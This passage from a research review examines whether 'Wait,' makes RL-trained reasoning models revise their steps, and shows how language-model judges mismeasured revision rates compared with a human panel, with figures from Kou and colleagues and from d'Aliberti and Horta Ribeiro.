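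The insertion test was meant to show whether the word itself makes the model revise. Kou and colleagues took 300 partial solutions whose last step was correct, inserted "Wait," or the neutral "Next,", and let the model continue. According to a language-model judge, the base model revised the step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". For the final RL-Zero checkpoint, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. Taken at face value, the word's effect more than doubled during RL, from 6.7 to 15.3 percentage points.

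But the judge was unreliable. On 40 continuations that people had also labelled, it found only 26.8% of the revisions. The planned alternative was a rule that detected whether the continuation gave a different value for the same quantity. By that rule, "Wait," caused no more changes than "Next,". But the rule also failed its check, because a second language model confirmed only 5 of the 50 changes the rule flagged. An effect appeared with the judge but not with the rule, and since both measurements were faulty, it remains unknown whether "wait" became more likely to trigger revisions.

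### A judge that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues also asked whether revisions became more common during RL-Zero. A panel of ten people with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences from the base and a late checkpoint, without knowing which was which. Two language models labelled the same sentences. After weighting the sentences to represent the full text, the shares that revise an earlier step were:

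| | Base | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The panel's labels show revisions becoming more common, while Qwen's show them becoming half as common. The panel's figure for the late checkpoint is imprecise (95% interval 4.4% to 36.0%), but even the lower end is above the 1.3% for the base.

Measuring a judge's overall agreement with the panel, the usual check, would not have revealed this problem. Qwen's kappa was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and many researchers would accept that. gpt-oss-20b scored only slightly higher, at 0.71, yet it got the trend right. Kappa was calculated on the sentences from both checkpoints together, so it can hide errors concentrated in one of them. At the base checkpoint, Qwen labelled 26.0% of sentences as revisions, although at most 1.3%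 could have been revisions. It therefore wrongly flagged at least a quarter of the sentences that contained no revision. At the late checkpoint, its total was close to the panel's.

Kou and colleagues therefore moved their results on revision rates out of the main text and based their conclusions on direct counts. The panel's members agreed on each label through discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

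d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, also studied RL checkpoints, but with a judge that matched people more closely. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with RL and had GPT-4o label over a million traces for a change of strategy partway through. GPT-4o found such changes in 6.31% of traces, and they did not become more common with training. On mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. The changes may be a sign of difficulty more than of insight, which fits with "wait" appearing more often after errors.

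GPT-4o's agreement with the human majority was 0.79, but its error rate could have varied between checkpoints. The procedure also counted a trace as having no change of strategy if it lacked certain cue words, so a model that kept changing strategy but stopped using those words would be counted as no longer changing strategy. Having people label traces without cue words from an early and a late checkpoint would show whether that happened.
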